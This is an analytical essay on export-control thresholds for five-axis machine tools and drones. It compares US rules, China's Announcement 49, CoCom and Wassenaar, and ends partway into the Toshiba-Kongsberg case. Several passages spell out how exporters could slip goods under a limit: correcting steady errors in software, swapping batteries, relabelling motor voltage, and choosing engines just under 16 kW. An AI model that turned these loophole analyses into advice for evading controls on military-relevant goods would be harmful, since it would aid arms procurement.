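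Five-axis mills got their accuracy limit in June 2013, four years after the assessment. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) set the limit at 3 µm for axes shorter than a metre and 4.5 µm for axes of one to two metres. For longer axes it was $4.5 + 7(L-2)$ µm, where $L$ is the travel in metres, so a machine with a four-metre axis needed a licence if it was accurate to 18.5 µm or better. A looser limit for longer axes makes sense because a long axis is harder to keep straight.

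The new limit had the same loophole as the older accuracy limits. Suppose the axis is exact at one end, and at the other end its five stops miss by 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4 µm. The average miss is 6.2 µm and the standard deviation about 0.16 µm, so $A$ comes to about 6.8 µm. Under a 3 µm limit, that machine is not accurate enough to be controlled, so it ships without a licence under this entry. The buyer then repeats the laser test, enters the misses in a table, and has the controller subtract them. This reduces $A$ to about 0.6 µm without any mechanical change to the machine.

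The controller can correct a steady error but not random scatter, so the solution was to measure only the scatter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) replaced positioning accuracy with "unidirectional positioning repeatability". This is four times the largest standard deviation for stops approached from one direction, and the list uses the smaller of the two directions' values. The machine in the example scores about 0.6 µm both before and after the buyer's correction. The bureau gave the loophole as one reason for the change. For used machines with no repeatability figure, it suggested a rule of thumb that the old accuracy number is usually one to three times the new one.

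As of August 2026, a machine tool is subject to export controls if even one of its linear axes meets the limit.

| Machine | Travel of the axis | Repeatability at or below which the entry applies |
|---|---|---|
| Five-axis mill | Under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
| Five-axis mill | 1 m to under 4 m | 1.4 µm |
| Five-axis mill | 4 m or more | 6.0 µm |
| Five-axis grinder | Under 1 m | 1.1 µm |
| Five-axis grinder | 1 m to under 4 m | 1.4 µm |
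| Five-axis grinder | 4 m or more | 6.0 µm |
| Four-axis mill, or lathe with two or more axes | Under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
| Four-axis mill, or lathe with two or more axes | 1 m or more | 1.1 µm |

Machines above these limits are not all free to go, because a separate entry, 2B201, applies the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own criteria.

A manufacturer can test every machine, or test five and publish their average result as the figure for the whole model. If the published figure is on the uncontrolled side of the limit but within 0.7 µm of it, the manufacturer should confirm it every eighteen months. This applies, for example, to a short-axis five-axis mill with a repeatability of 1.5 µm. The recheck catches production lines that become more precise after the manufacturer has classified the model.

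Oddly, though, the table's milling limits include no measure of the two rotary axes. A rotary axis that stops 10 seconds of arc from its target puts a point 300 mm from the centre about 15 µm out of place, far more than any error in the table. Officials are in effect assuming that a company able to build a very repeatable straight axis also builds good rotary ones. That is reasonable for established makers, but a buyer could put a better rotary table on a rougher machine. The list partly covers that case with an entry for tables that tilt and turn a part under simultaneous control.

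### How quickly a number ages

A threshold is useful for as long as ordinary civilian products stay on the free side of it. If officials set the limit at $k$ times the performance of ordinary products, and those products improve by a fraction $g$ each year, civilian goods reach the limit after

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. With a limit at twice the ordinary performance and improvement of 10 percent a year, that takes about seven years. At 40 percent a year it takes two, which is about as long as several governments need to agree on a new entry.

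Export-control limits for machine tools have changed slowly. Between 2015 and 2026 the repeatability limit for short five-axis mills went from 1.1 µm to 0.9 µm, and the limits for longer ones did not change. Limits for electronics have changed faster. In a 2015 rule, the bureau raised the data-rate limit for one family of programmable chips from 200 to 500 gigabits per second. In 2012 it had raised the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram. Drones consist largely of electronics and batteries, so a threshold for them probably needs revising much more often than one for mills.

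### Redrawing the drone limit in Washington

American officials also control complete drones, under entry 9A012. Until 2026, a civilian drone came under national-security controls if it could fly beyond the operator's natural sight and stay up for an hour. A drone that could stay up for 30 minutes was also controlled if it could take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h). Most commercial drones met one of those tests, according to the law firm Steptoe.

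The bureau loosened this in two steps. First, in January 2026, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) kept the technical thresholds but let exporters send drones in the 30-to-60-minute class to most Wassenaar members without a licence. Previously, only Australia, Canada and Britain had been exempt. The bureau expected this change to save only about 30 licence applications a year, which suggests that the thresholds themselves were the real constraint.

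On 13 August a final rule raised the endurance limit from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the gust test. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that many of the old measures no longer drew a meaningful security distinction. American companies can now export drones with less than three hours' endurance to most of the world without a licence.

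The bureau kept three backstops. A drone with a range of 300 km or more stays under missile controls however long it flies. Any drone carrying a listed thermal camera, laser or motion sensor stays under the stricter rules, because a buyer could otherwise get the sensor by buying a cheap drone and removing it. Exporters also still need a licence for military users in certain countries. The law firm WSGR points out that this last requirement now covers slightly more drones. Those that fly beyond sight for less than 30 minutes used to be outside the entry but are now inside it, so a seller to China, for example, has to check that the buyer is not a military user.

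Endurance is easy to define but also easy to manipulate. The American definition specifies still air at sea level, but not the load or the battery. The power a multirotor needs to hover rises with the 3/2 power of its mass $m$, so its hover time is proportional to $E/m^{3/2}$, where $E$ is the battery's energy. For example, a drone that weighs 2 kg, including a 1 kg battery holding 180 watt-hours, might hover for about 24 minutes. With a 1.5 kg warhead added, it would hover for only about 10. Without the warhead, but with lithium-ion cells that weigh the same as the original battery and hold 250 watt-hours, it would hover for about 34. Changing the battery, which the seller can ship separately, therefore moves the drone across a 30-minute limit.

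### Announcement 49

China makes most of the world's small drones and their parts, so its thresholds matter more to a drone factory than American ones do. On 19 October 2026 the commerce ministry, the customs administration and the military's equipment department issued *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026), or Announcement 49, which took effect on 18 November.

China and the United States now both begin close scrutiny of complete drones at three hours of flight time. China kept the 30-minute and gust tests that Washington dropped, but *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that an exporter of a drone that flies for 30 minutes to three hours can simply register each shipment and receive an export certificate.

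The American drone entry and Announcement 49 differ greatly on parts. Announcement 49 lists them in detail, while the January version of the American entry named only piston or rotary engines for flight above 15,240 m (50,000 feet) and kits that turn crewed aircraft into drones. In August the bureau eased controls on minor parts of military drones, including propellers, chargers and mounts.

| | United States, since August 2026 | China, since 18 November 2026 |
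|---|---|---|
| Drone under 30 minutes | Listed if it flies beyond sight; licence for a few destinations and military users | Not listed, unless it has long range or a large spray tank |
| Drone from 30 minutes to under 3 hours | As above | Listed if it flies beyond sight and handles 46.3 km/h gusts; registration for each shipment |
| Drone of 3 hours or more | Licence for almost all destinations | Licence |
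| Autopilot | Not in the drone entry | Any that is specially designed for drones |
| Engine | For flight above 15,240 m | Above 16 kW; turbojets of 400 N or more; piston or rotary engines for flight above 15,420 m |
| Radio | Not in the drone entry | For listed drones: 30 dBm or more on the aircraft, or a station that controls more than ten aircraft |
| Propeller motor | Not in the drone entry | At least 48 V, 3 kW and 3 kW/kg, and at most 3,000 rpm |
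| Speed controller | Not in the drone entry | For listed motors: at least 48 V and 3 kW |
| Carbon-fibre propeller blade | Not in the drone entry | At least 762 mm from hub centre to tip, or 648 mm from root to tip if the blade is separate, or any with variable pitch |

The Chinese altitude limit for engines appears to contain an error. It is written as 15,420 m (50,000 feet), but 50,000 feet is 15,240 m. Few engines fall in the 180 m between the two figures, but an exporter's lawyer could choose either one.

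The radio limit is 30 dBm, or one watt, where a power $P$ in dBm is $10\log_{10}(P/1\,\text{mW})$. It applies to the power radiated in the strongest direction, which depends on the antenna as well as the transmitter. A half-watt transmitter (27 dBm) reaches the limit with an antenna that doubles the power in one direction. Here too, the seller can ship the transmitter and antenna separately.

Announcement 49 also restricts the know-how for controlling listed drones singly or in swarms, navigating by inertial sensors or by matching the terrain below, resisting the jamming of satellite signals, and avoiding obstacles. Separate entries cover the design of light polar drones that work at −30 °C, counter-drone technology, and the remote control of ground robots.

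### Testing an FPV drone

The propeller-motor entry covers only motors that meet all four of its conditions. The figures below are typical for an FPV drone with seven-inch propellers and a six-cell lithium battery.

| Condition | Limit | Typical FPV motor | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated voltage | 48 V or more | About 22 V | No |
| Rated power | 3 kW or more | About 1 kW | No |
| Power for its weight | 3 kW/kg or more | About 20 kW/kg | Yes |
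| Rated speed | 3,000 rpm or less | Well over 10,000 rpm | No |

The motor meets only the power-to-weight condition, so it needs no licence. No FPV motor could come close to needing one, because of the speed condition. A propeller's thrust is $C\rho n^2D^4$, where $\rho$ is the density of air, $n$ the number of turns per second, $D$ the diameter and $C$ a constant of about 0.1 for these propellers. A 2 kg drone on four seven-inch propellers needs about 12,000 rpm to hover. Thrust varies with the square of speed, so at 3,000 rpm the same propellers would lift a sixteenth as much, or 125 g, which is less than the weight of the four motors. Slow, powerful motors turn propellers more than a metre across, which lift crop sprayers and cargo drones.

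The four-way test also lets some makers of those larger motors escape control, because a motor that falls outside any one of the four conditions is exempt, and an exporter can change whichever is cheapest. A lithium cell has a nominal voltage of 3.7 V and reaches 4.2 V when full, so a twelve-cell pack has a nominal voltage of 44.4 V and reaches 50.4 V when full. A motor rated for such a pack is below or above 48 V depending on which figure its maker prints on the label. A maker could also rewind a motor to turn at 3,100 rpm.

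The FPV drone's speed controller falls outside the controls because it serves an unlisted motor. The seven-inch propeller is also uncontrolled because its blades are a tenth of the listed length. Many FPV video transmitters exceed 30 dBm (one watt), but the radio entry covers only equipment designed for drones that the announcement lists, and a drone that flies for 20 minutes is not listed.

The autopilot entry has no numerical threshold and covers every autopilot specially designed for uncrewed aircraft. A flight controller is the autopilot of a small drone, so on a plain reading the entry covers it, whatever its price. An exporter might reply that hobbyists put the same board in racing models. Announcement 49 exempts models built for recreation or competition from one of its entries for complete drones, but has no such exemption for autopilots. Customs officers will have to decide case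 by case, for boards that sellers ship by the thousand. Officials who leave out a number avoid setting a threshold that becomes outdated, but they lose the quick, uniform answer that a threshold provides.

### Testing a Shahed-type drone

The piston engine of a Shahed is a clearer case. It derives from the Limbach L550E, a German four-cylinder engine with a peak power of about 37 kW, and is well over the Chinese limit of 16 kW. The limit applies to maximum continuous power, which is lower than peak power, but the continuous figure would have to be less than 43 percent of the peak to fall below it. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) confirms that some of the engines under the new rules are used in the Shaheds that Russia assembles at Alabuga, in Tatarstan.

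A designer could still build a long-range drone with an unlisted engine of up to 16 kW, but it would have to be lighter than a Shahed, which weighs roughly 200 kg. A propeller turns perhaps 70 percent of an engine's power into useful work, which leaves about 11 kW from a 16 kW engine. At 180 km/h that overcomes 224 N of drag. If the drone's wings give seven newtons of lift for each newton of drag, a fair guess for this shape, the engine can hold up about 160 kg. The designer would have to cut at least a fifth of the Shahed's weight, mostly from the fuel or the warhead, and would have no power left over for climbing. Smaller drones, such as the Gerbera decoys that Russia sends with its Shaheds, fly on engines of a few kilowatts, far below the limit.

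With the same wings, 400 N of jet thrust supports about 285 kg in level flight, so a heavier jet-powered drone needs a listed engine.

A one-watt transmitter designed for the Shahed also needs a licence because the drone flies for more than three hours, while an equally powerful transmitter designed for an FPV drone does not. The Shahed's autopilot falls under the entry that has no numerical threshold.

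The engine limit still has a weak point because it applies to engines specially designed for drones, and a piston engine of 20 or 30 kW can also drive a powered paraglider or a very light aircraft. An exporter can say the engine was designed for one of those uses without misstating its power.

Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential sanctions commissioner, thanked China for the new controls and called for strict enforcement, The Moscow Times reports. Ukraine had given Beijing details of the parts and their Chinese makers. But Vlasiuk said the rules still did not cover some critical components of Russian drones. The FPV motor fits that description, as do the cameras and small onboard computers, which Announcement 49 does not list at all.

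### Goods close to the line

Announcement 49 includes a measure against sellers who stay just under a threshold. Exporters of listed goods must give customs the technical figures and mark the goods as controlled on the declaration. Exporters of unlisted goods must also give the figures, and mark the goods as uncontrolled, if the figures are close to a limit (such as a 15 kW drone engine) or if they meet the limit but the stated use is not controlled (such as a 20 kW engine for paragliders). If customs officers doubt the declaration, they can question it and hold the goods until they have an answer.

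China's declaration requirement goes further than the American recheck of machine tools, in which makers measure again but do not report each sale to customs. It will give Chinese officials a record of the shipments most likely to be evasions. If a factory that used to sell 20 kW engines begins to sell large numbers rated at 15.9 kW, the declarations should show the change.

Announcement 49 does not define "close". The American rule sets a margin of 0.7 µm, but a Chinese exporter has to guess whether 12 kW is close to 16 kW. Honest companies will probably declare too much, which adds work for customs, and dishonest ones can claim they misjudged what counts as close. The duty to declare also does not cover FPV motors, which are far from the limits.

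### Numbers for autonomy

One entry in Announcement 49 sets thresholds for a machine's ability to work with little human help. It covers technology for people and software to share control of ground robots on difficult terrain where communications are poor. The technology needs a licence if it meets all of five conditions:

- it compresses images by at least 75 percent, by sending the content that matters instead of every pixel;
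- it rebuilds each image within 150 milliseconds;
- the robot's own computer correctly breaks down at least 70 percent of the multi-step tasks it receives;
- it responds to ordinary language within one second;
- it completes at least 95 percent of its tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

The time limits can be tested with a clock, but the success rates are harder to test because the entry names no test course, set of tasks or number of trials. A robot might succeed 99 times in 100 in a gravel yard and 60 times in 100 in a ruined building, and both are unfamiliar surroundings. Even on a fixed course, a system that succeeds 92 percent of the time in the long run would by chance score 95 or better in about 18 of every 100 tests of 100 trials each. Machine-tool officials had the same trouble when each country measured accuracy in its own way, and they needed a common international standard before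 they could compare their figures, but engineers have no equivalent standard for a robot's judgement.

A limit of 95 percent is also better suited to a delivery robot than to a weapon. Militaries at war accept far lower success rates from cheap, expendable machines. An armed robot that completes six missions in ten can be worth building, and the technology behind it would need no licence under this entry.

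Neither China nor the United States has a threshold for small drones based on whether the drone picks its own target. The Chinese entries on autonomous navigation and swarms apply only to technology for listed drones, so they don't cover short-endurance FPV drones. The American rules depend on endurance, range, certain sensors and the buyer. A piloted FPV drone and one that picks its own target would therefore get the same result on every numerical test in both sets of rules if their other parts matched.

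## Getting every supplier to join

A threshold restrains only the exporters whose governments enforce it. How many outside sellers it takes to defeat a control depends on how much the buyer wants. If a buyer needs $Q$ items a year and suppliers outside the control can spare $K$, the control leaves the buyer short by

$$S = \max(0,\ Q - K).$$

Suppose the world's factories build 5,000 machines of some type each year, and 4,750 of them come from countries that enforce an export control. A navy that needs ten can buy them from the other makers, even though the control covers 95 percent of production. A buyer that needs large quantities is more vulnerable. A factory that builds two million FPV drones a year needs eight million motors, and if suppliers outside the control could sell it only one million, it could build just an eighth of its drones.

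### The grinders that a Swiss company also used

A ball bearing holds a spinning shaft on steel balls that run in grooves between two rings. Manufacturers finish the grooves on grinding machines, and the rounder the groove, the more steadily the shaft turns. The most precise small bearings go into gyroscopes, whose spinning wheels help a missile keep track of its direction. A 100 g wheel with a radius of 2 cm, spinning at 24,000 rpm, drifts by about 0.02 degrees an hour if its centre of mass is 0.01 µm out of place along the axle.

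In 1961 the Commerce Department revoked licences to ship bearing-making equipment to the Soviet Union because the bearings could be used in strategic weapons as well as civilian goods. According to GAO's 1983 study, when an American bearing manufacturer sought similar licences in 1972, a committee of officials from several departments unanimously recommended refusal. The officials knew that several foreign companies made comparable equipment and that recent efforts to control it through CoCom had failed.

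The White House received the recommendation just before President Nixon's visit to Moscow and did not adopt it. After Nixon returned, the government decided to reconsider, arguing that the Soviets could get comparable machines elsewhere. This contradicted Nixon's stated policy, which ruled out that argument whenever an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold miniature bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. The technician watched American and Swiss grinders run side by side, talked at length with a senior plant official, and concluded without reservation that the machines were comparable. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection. The committee reversed itself with little discussion, and the Commerce Department issued the licences four months after the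 committee had voted to refuse them. Every reviewing official knew that the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings.

The Defense Department never addressed whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling. This was realistic, because although Switzerland stayed outside CoCom, it had reached an informal understanding with the United States in 1951, the Hotz-Linder agreement, to limit strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. The technician's visit also did not establish how many grinders the Swiss could deliver, or how soon. If they could supply only a few a year, the American machines added a great deal to the Soviet supply.

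### Five mills for the Kama River truck plant

In the same year an American company received licences to sell five milling machines to the Kama River plant, a huge truck factory that the Soviet Union was building with Western equipment. Three were numerically controlled. The other two were tracer machines, in which a stylus follows the surface of a model and the cutter copies its movement. The five machines were the first goods under CoCom embargo that the United States licensed for the project.

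GAO found that officials had accepted the case for foreign availability without visiting a foreign factory or talking to other machine-tool makers. For the tracer machines, they relied on what they already knew about the industry and on the applicant, who had sent a letter describing strong Swiss and West German competition for the order. A more thorough technical review of the numerically controlled machines concluded that Sweden, West Germany and Italy could supply them, and as far as GAO could tell, nobody on the committee questioned that conclusion.

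West Germany and Italy belonged to CoCom, where a sale of embargoed machines needed every member's consent, including America's. Washington therefore had the power to block some of the sales it was citing as unavoidable competition. The review also noted that CoCom had already let another member export numerically controlled machines. Each exception granted to one ally could be used to argue for another.

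The committee focused instead on whether Nixon's wish to take part in the truck project extended to embargoed machines. Its members also knew of an American proposal to drop such machines from the embargo. The government had not adopted the proposal, but everyone except the Defense Department's representative seemed to favour it, and they recommended approval.

### The four-part test

American law now spells out what officials must establish before they can call an item available abroad. The rules in the eCFR, which apply only to items controlled for national security, set four conditions:

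- **Available in fact.** The target country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** The target country can get enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant.
- **Comparable quality.** The item has the characteristics on the control list and is alike in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life.

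The third condition amounts to $S = 0$ in the formula above, and it is the one that officials skipped in the grinder case.

Watts and colleagues applied the test to five-axis machines in 2009. They found 45 companies making 183 models of five-axis mills and similar machines in places that needed an American licence to buy them. Taiwan had 22 of the companies, China 20, and Brazil, India and Russia one each. One company was not enough to show sufficient quantity, but 20 or more were, so they concluded that the mills were available to China and Taiwan. They lacked the data to make such a finding for five-axis grinders.

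This foreign supply came partly through companies in the countries that controlled exports. Okuma of Japan owned 51 percent of a joint venture with Beijing No. 1 Machine Tool, and in 2005 the Dalian Machine Tool Group bought 70 percent of Zimmermann, a German maker of large five-axis mills, to get its technology. Companies from Japan, Germany, Italy and the United States also ran machine-tool factories in China or Taiwan. A government that allows such deals helps create the foreign suppliers that its exporters will later cite as a reason to lift the control.

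The test is open to abuse because the company that wants the sale also supplies much of the evidence. To show that an item is available in fact, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts evidence such as a foreign advertisement or a memorandum of a conversation with a third party. Officials still have to weigh this evidence, but an advertisement shows only that somebody hopes to sell a machine. Two governments can also each justify a sale by pointing to the other's exporters. In 1972 the abuse was simpler, since the US government wanted better relations with Moscow and found the evidence afterwards.

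Officials can also make the opposite mistake and keep a control that only loses their own exporters business. The law lets the President do this on national-security grounds, but requires active negotiations with the governments whose companies supply the item. Had that rule applied in 1972, a President who refused the grinder licences despite the Swiss machines would have had to negotiate with the Swiss government. The rule appears to be little used. The definitions date from 1996 and 1997, and their list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, all now NATO members.

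### Vetoes over sales and vetoes over lists

Each CoCom member could veto both the common list, which needed unanimous agreement, and individual sales. A government needed CoCom's permission to license the most sophisticated goods, according to McLaughlin (1990) in *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that wanted to keep the controls strict. Governments handled less sensitive applications themselves. In 1989 the US Commerce Department reviewed about 1,800 applications for exports to the Soviet Union and granted 1,251. Goods between the two levels of sensitivity fell under prior notice, which let a government approve a sale once it had told the other members. CoCom moved some items to that looser rule in July 1990.

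The strictest member could veto any sale, and the most lenient could veto any proposed new control. The United States often vetoed sales, and its allies resented it. West Germany pushed hardest to relax the rules, and by 1989 some members of its parliament were proposing to abolish CoCom.

The Wassenaar Arrangement kept members' veto over the control list but dropped their veto over each other's sales, so each government now approves its own. Its designers wanted Russia to join, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that the talks followed a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets. If a member licenses a sale that another refused in the past three years, it should notify the group within 60 days, by which time the goods may already have shipped.

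| | CoCom | Wassenaar | EU additions since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an item to the list | Every member agrees | Every member agrees, including Russia | The European Commission acts on commitments by EU states |
| Approving a sensitive sale | Every member agrees | The exporter's government alone | The exporter's government alone |
| What other governments learn | The proposed sale, in advance | Certain sales and refusals, afterwards | Refusals; a government must consult before approving a sale that another has refused |

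### Updating the list around Russia

Russia's veto over the Wassenaar list has mattered more since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia vetoed several additions in 2025. The European Commission (2025) attributed the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

Members still agree on smaller revisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updates to entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes, paragliders and ceramic composites. Members also removed from the list some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Russia has evidently accepted these changes while blocking some of the controls on newer technology that other members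 want.

Those members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. They can do this easily because Wassenaar lets each government control more than the common list requires. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, seven EU states had put such items on national lists before the EU acted as a whole. In November 2025 the EU gave the items their own numbers, the "500 series". *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit, describes them as items that EU states had endorsed but the control regimes could not unanimously agree on. Britain scheduled similar entries for 16 December, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

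The EU did this again with its 2026 update, which combines the regimes' decisions from 2025 with further commitments that EU states accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update took effect on 20 November. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters, lists additions to the 500 series that include equipment for making advanced chips, semiconductor power switches and inductive absolute rotary encoders. Rotary encoders measure the angle of a shaft, and both robot joints and the rotary tables of machine tools need that measurement.

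This workaround suits goods that a few like-minded countries make. Most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment comes from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so those three governments can restrict it without Russia's consent. The workaround is much less effective for small drone parts, because China makes most of them and belongs neither to Wassenaar nor to the groups formed inside it.

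### Where the parts come from

China's position is strongest in materials and weakest in precision mechanics. The International Energy Agency estimated that China accounted for 94 percent of the world's sintered permanent magnets, the type used in compact motors, in 2024. It also found that China made more than three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide that year, although most of them went into cars. There is no comparably solid figure for drone motors or cameras, partly because international customs codes sort electric motors by type and power, not by use.

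| Part | China's position | Suppliers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sintered magnets | 94 percent of output in 2024 | Japan, small producers in Europe and the United States |
| Battery cells | More than three quarters of all cells sold in 2024 | South Korea, Japan |
| Small drone motors | Dominant, with no reliable count | Newer factories in several countries, including Ukraine |
| FPV cameras | Dominant in assembly, with no reliable count | Image sensors largely from Japan and South Korea |
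| Strain-wave gears | Strong and growing | Japan, the traditional leader |

Gears are the closest parallel to machine tools. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan long dominated the market, and Japan belongs to Wassenaar. But China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and that demand has given Chinese gear makers a large home market in which to catch up. A control led by Japan would therefore become less effective each year. Cameras need image sensors, and Japan's Sony makes roughly half the world's supply by value, but it sells so many for phones that a drone maker's order would be hard to notice.

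American drone companies depend on China too. Many still buy parts such as motors, batteries, radios, sensors, cameras and navigation equipment there, according to McNabb (2026) in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*. Drone factories in Texas and in Russia's Tatarstan region can rely on the same suppliers in Shenzhen.

### What China has used its licences for

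In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and told customers it would ration batteries to one per drone until it found another supplier.

China then turned to magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Two of the elements, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength in heat, such as that inside a car's motor. Licences came slowly, and in May China exported about 1,200 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, down about three quarters from a year earlier. Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week. In October China announced much wider rules, then suspended them for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met and the United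 States made concessions of its own.

The magnet licences put heavy pressure on carmakers, but they would have affected a drone factory much less. The magnets in a motor for a seven-inch FPV drone weigh about 10 g at most, so a factory making two million four-motor drones a year would need around 80 tonnes. China exported about 58,000 tonnes in 2024. Even in the worst month of 2025, the factory would have needed about half of 1 percent of that month's exports. The rules also covered magnets and their materials but not finished motors, so a foreign drone maker could avoid them by buying complete motors.

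China's commerce ministry issued Announcement 34 on 5 August 2026, and it took effect the same day. It requires strict case-by-case review of listed drones and drone parts exported to the United States, but does not ban these exports. They can no longer use the simpler procedures open to other destinations. McNabb expects slower deliveries more than shortages, with smaller manufacturers worst affected because they have fewer suppliers to turn to.

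Two weeks earlier, China had barred exports of dual-use goods to 14 EU entities, including Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, and Lafert, an Italian manufacturer of electric motors. It also forbade anyone abroad to pass them dual-use goods of Chinese origin. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but its spokesperson said the measures responded to EU sanctions on 14 companies from the mainland and Hong Kong, which the EU had imposed as part of a package against Russia. ABC News' *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities for Russia-related sanctions* (2026) called the move retaliation, and the fact that both lists had 14 names supports that reading.

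### Whether China could make a control work

A government that controls most of the supply can act without the consensus that Wassenaar's 42 members need. Announcement 34 took effect on the day China issued it, whereas Wassenaar members took four years to act on the American recommendation for an accuracy limit on five-axis mills. If China refused to sell small motors to a country that needed eight million a year, few other suppliers could fill the gap quickly. The collapse in magnet exports in 2025 shows that Chinese licensing can stop shipments, even to rich and determined buyers.

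China has also taken a step in this direction with Announcement 49, which covers some of the engines in Russia's Shahed-type drones. Such rules benefit China too, because cheap attack drones can reach its ships, pipelines and cities as easily as anyone else's, and Chinese companies lose access to European markets when their parts turn up in drone wreckage.

The first reason not to rely on China is that it has chosen not to control exports of FPV motors, cameras and small computers. Russia gets nearly 90 percent of its sanctioned technology from China, up from 80 percent a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Moscow Times. To control these parts, China would have to restrict a trade that supports its closest large partner in the middle of a war. Announcement 49 took effect on the day Vladimir Putin arrived in Shenzhen for talks with Xi and Trump. The timing may have been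 a coincidence, since the ministry had set the date a month before, but the rules came into force during the kind of bargaining that led China to suspend its wider rare-earth rules in 2025.

Licences also let Beijing choose which buyers get parts, which a ban would not. Ukrainian factories buy many of the same Chinese parts as Russian ones, and nobody outside the Chinese government can see which applications it approves. If officials granted licences for Russia and delayed Ukraine's, the rule would leave Ukraine worse off, even though Ukraine welcomed it. CoCom members could see one another's proposed exceptions and object to them, but no outside government can do that with China's licences.

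Autonomy adds another difficulty, because China does not appear to want to restrict it in small drones. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. An FPV drone that chose which truck to attack but had an off switch would fall outside that definition.

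Chinese cooperation is therefore worth seeking for parts that have few other sources and that a licence officer can recognise, above all engines. But relying on it would be a mistake, because a foreign government cannot replace China's controls if Beijing changes its mind. Each time Beijing uses them to put pressure on other countries, it also gives customers a reason to build factories elsewhere. McNabb expects American drone makers to buy more from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada. That would weaken China's hold over American companies, but it would help Ukraine less, because Russian factories could keep buying Chinese parts.

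Outsiders will soon have some evidence of how strictly China enforces Announcement 49. Investigators have found parts only about three months old in a Shahed. By the spring of 2027, then, wreckage should show whether Chinese engines built after the rules took effect are still reaching Russia.

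## Licensing sales and checking what buyers and sellers declare

A company that applies for an export licence states what the item is and who will use it for what, and officials cannot confirm either statement from their desks. China's new licences for drone engines depend on the same two statements. Companies have made false statements of both kinds in well-known machine-tool cases. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway misdescribed the equipment they were selling to the Soviet Union. In 1994 a Chinese state company gave a false destination for machines it was buying from McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft maker.

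### How officials judge an application

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) lists four questions that the US Defense Department asked about dual-use sales in the 1980s: whether the item suited the stated civilian purpose, whether the buyer did any military work that could use it, how hard it would be to divert, and whether the buyer could divert it unnoticed. Officials can answer the first question from technical data and the second from intelligence reports. The last two depend largely on the item, since a 200-tonne mill is harder to move secretly than a pallet of circuit boards.

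In the 2000s the Bureau of Industry and Security had 39 days to decide a licence application, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant or for a senior committee to resolve disagreements between departments. Watts and colleagues found that applications for five-axis mills and grinders took 45 days by this count, or 70 calendar days, compared with 32 days by the same count for all goods. Licences for China took about three and a half months. Swiss companies usually got an answer from their own government in two to four weeks, and some European makers advertised at trade fairs that their customers could avoid the wait for an American licence.

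Much of this work concerned sales that never took place. When Watts and colleagues counted, American exporters had used only 23 percent of the 148 licences issued for five-axis machine tools from 2004 to 2007. One company had received 90 of them and used six. The bureau did not ask for a purchase order before it reviewed a case, and many customers cancelled or bought from a competitor. One Chinese buyer gave up after seven months because the licence conditions were too strict.

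For sales between CoCom countries, the importing country's government also issued a certificate that the buyer would receive the goods and would not re-export them without permission, and later confirmed the delivery. These documents guarded against buyers who passed goods on to the Soviet bloc, but not against an exporter who applied openly to sell to the Soviet Union and lied about the goods. Each government also decided for itself which sales to bring to the committee. Wrubel recounts that when an American company asked in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses, investigators learned that France had already sold similar ones without asking CoCom. The committee still refused the American sale because the French never admitted to theirs.

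### Propeller mills under a false name

The Soviet foreign trade organisation Tekmashimport, which had links to the KGB, wanted machines to make large ship propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, which approached Toshiba Machine. Toshiba Machine sold through its usual export broker, C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, to avoid making licensing officials suspicious. Kongsberg's trading subsidiary supplied the numerical controllers and the software for designing propellers.

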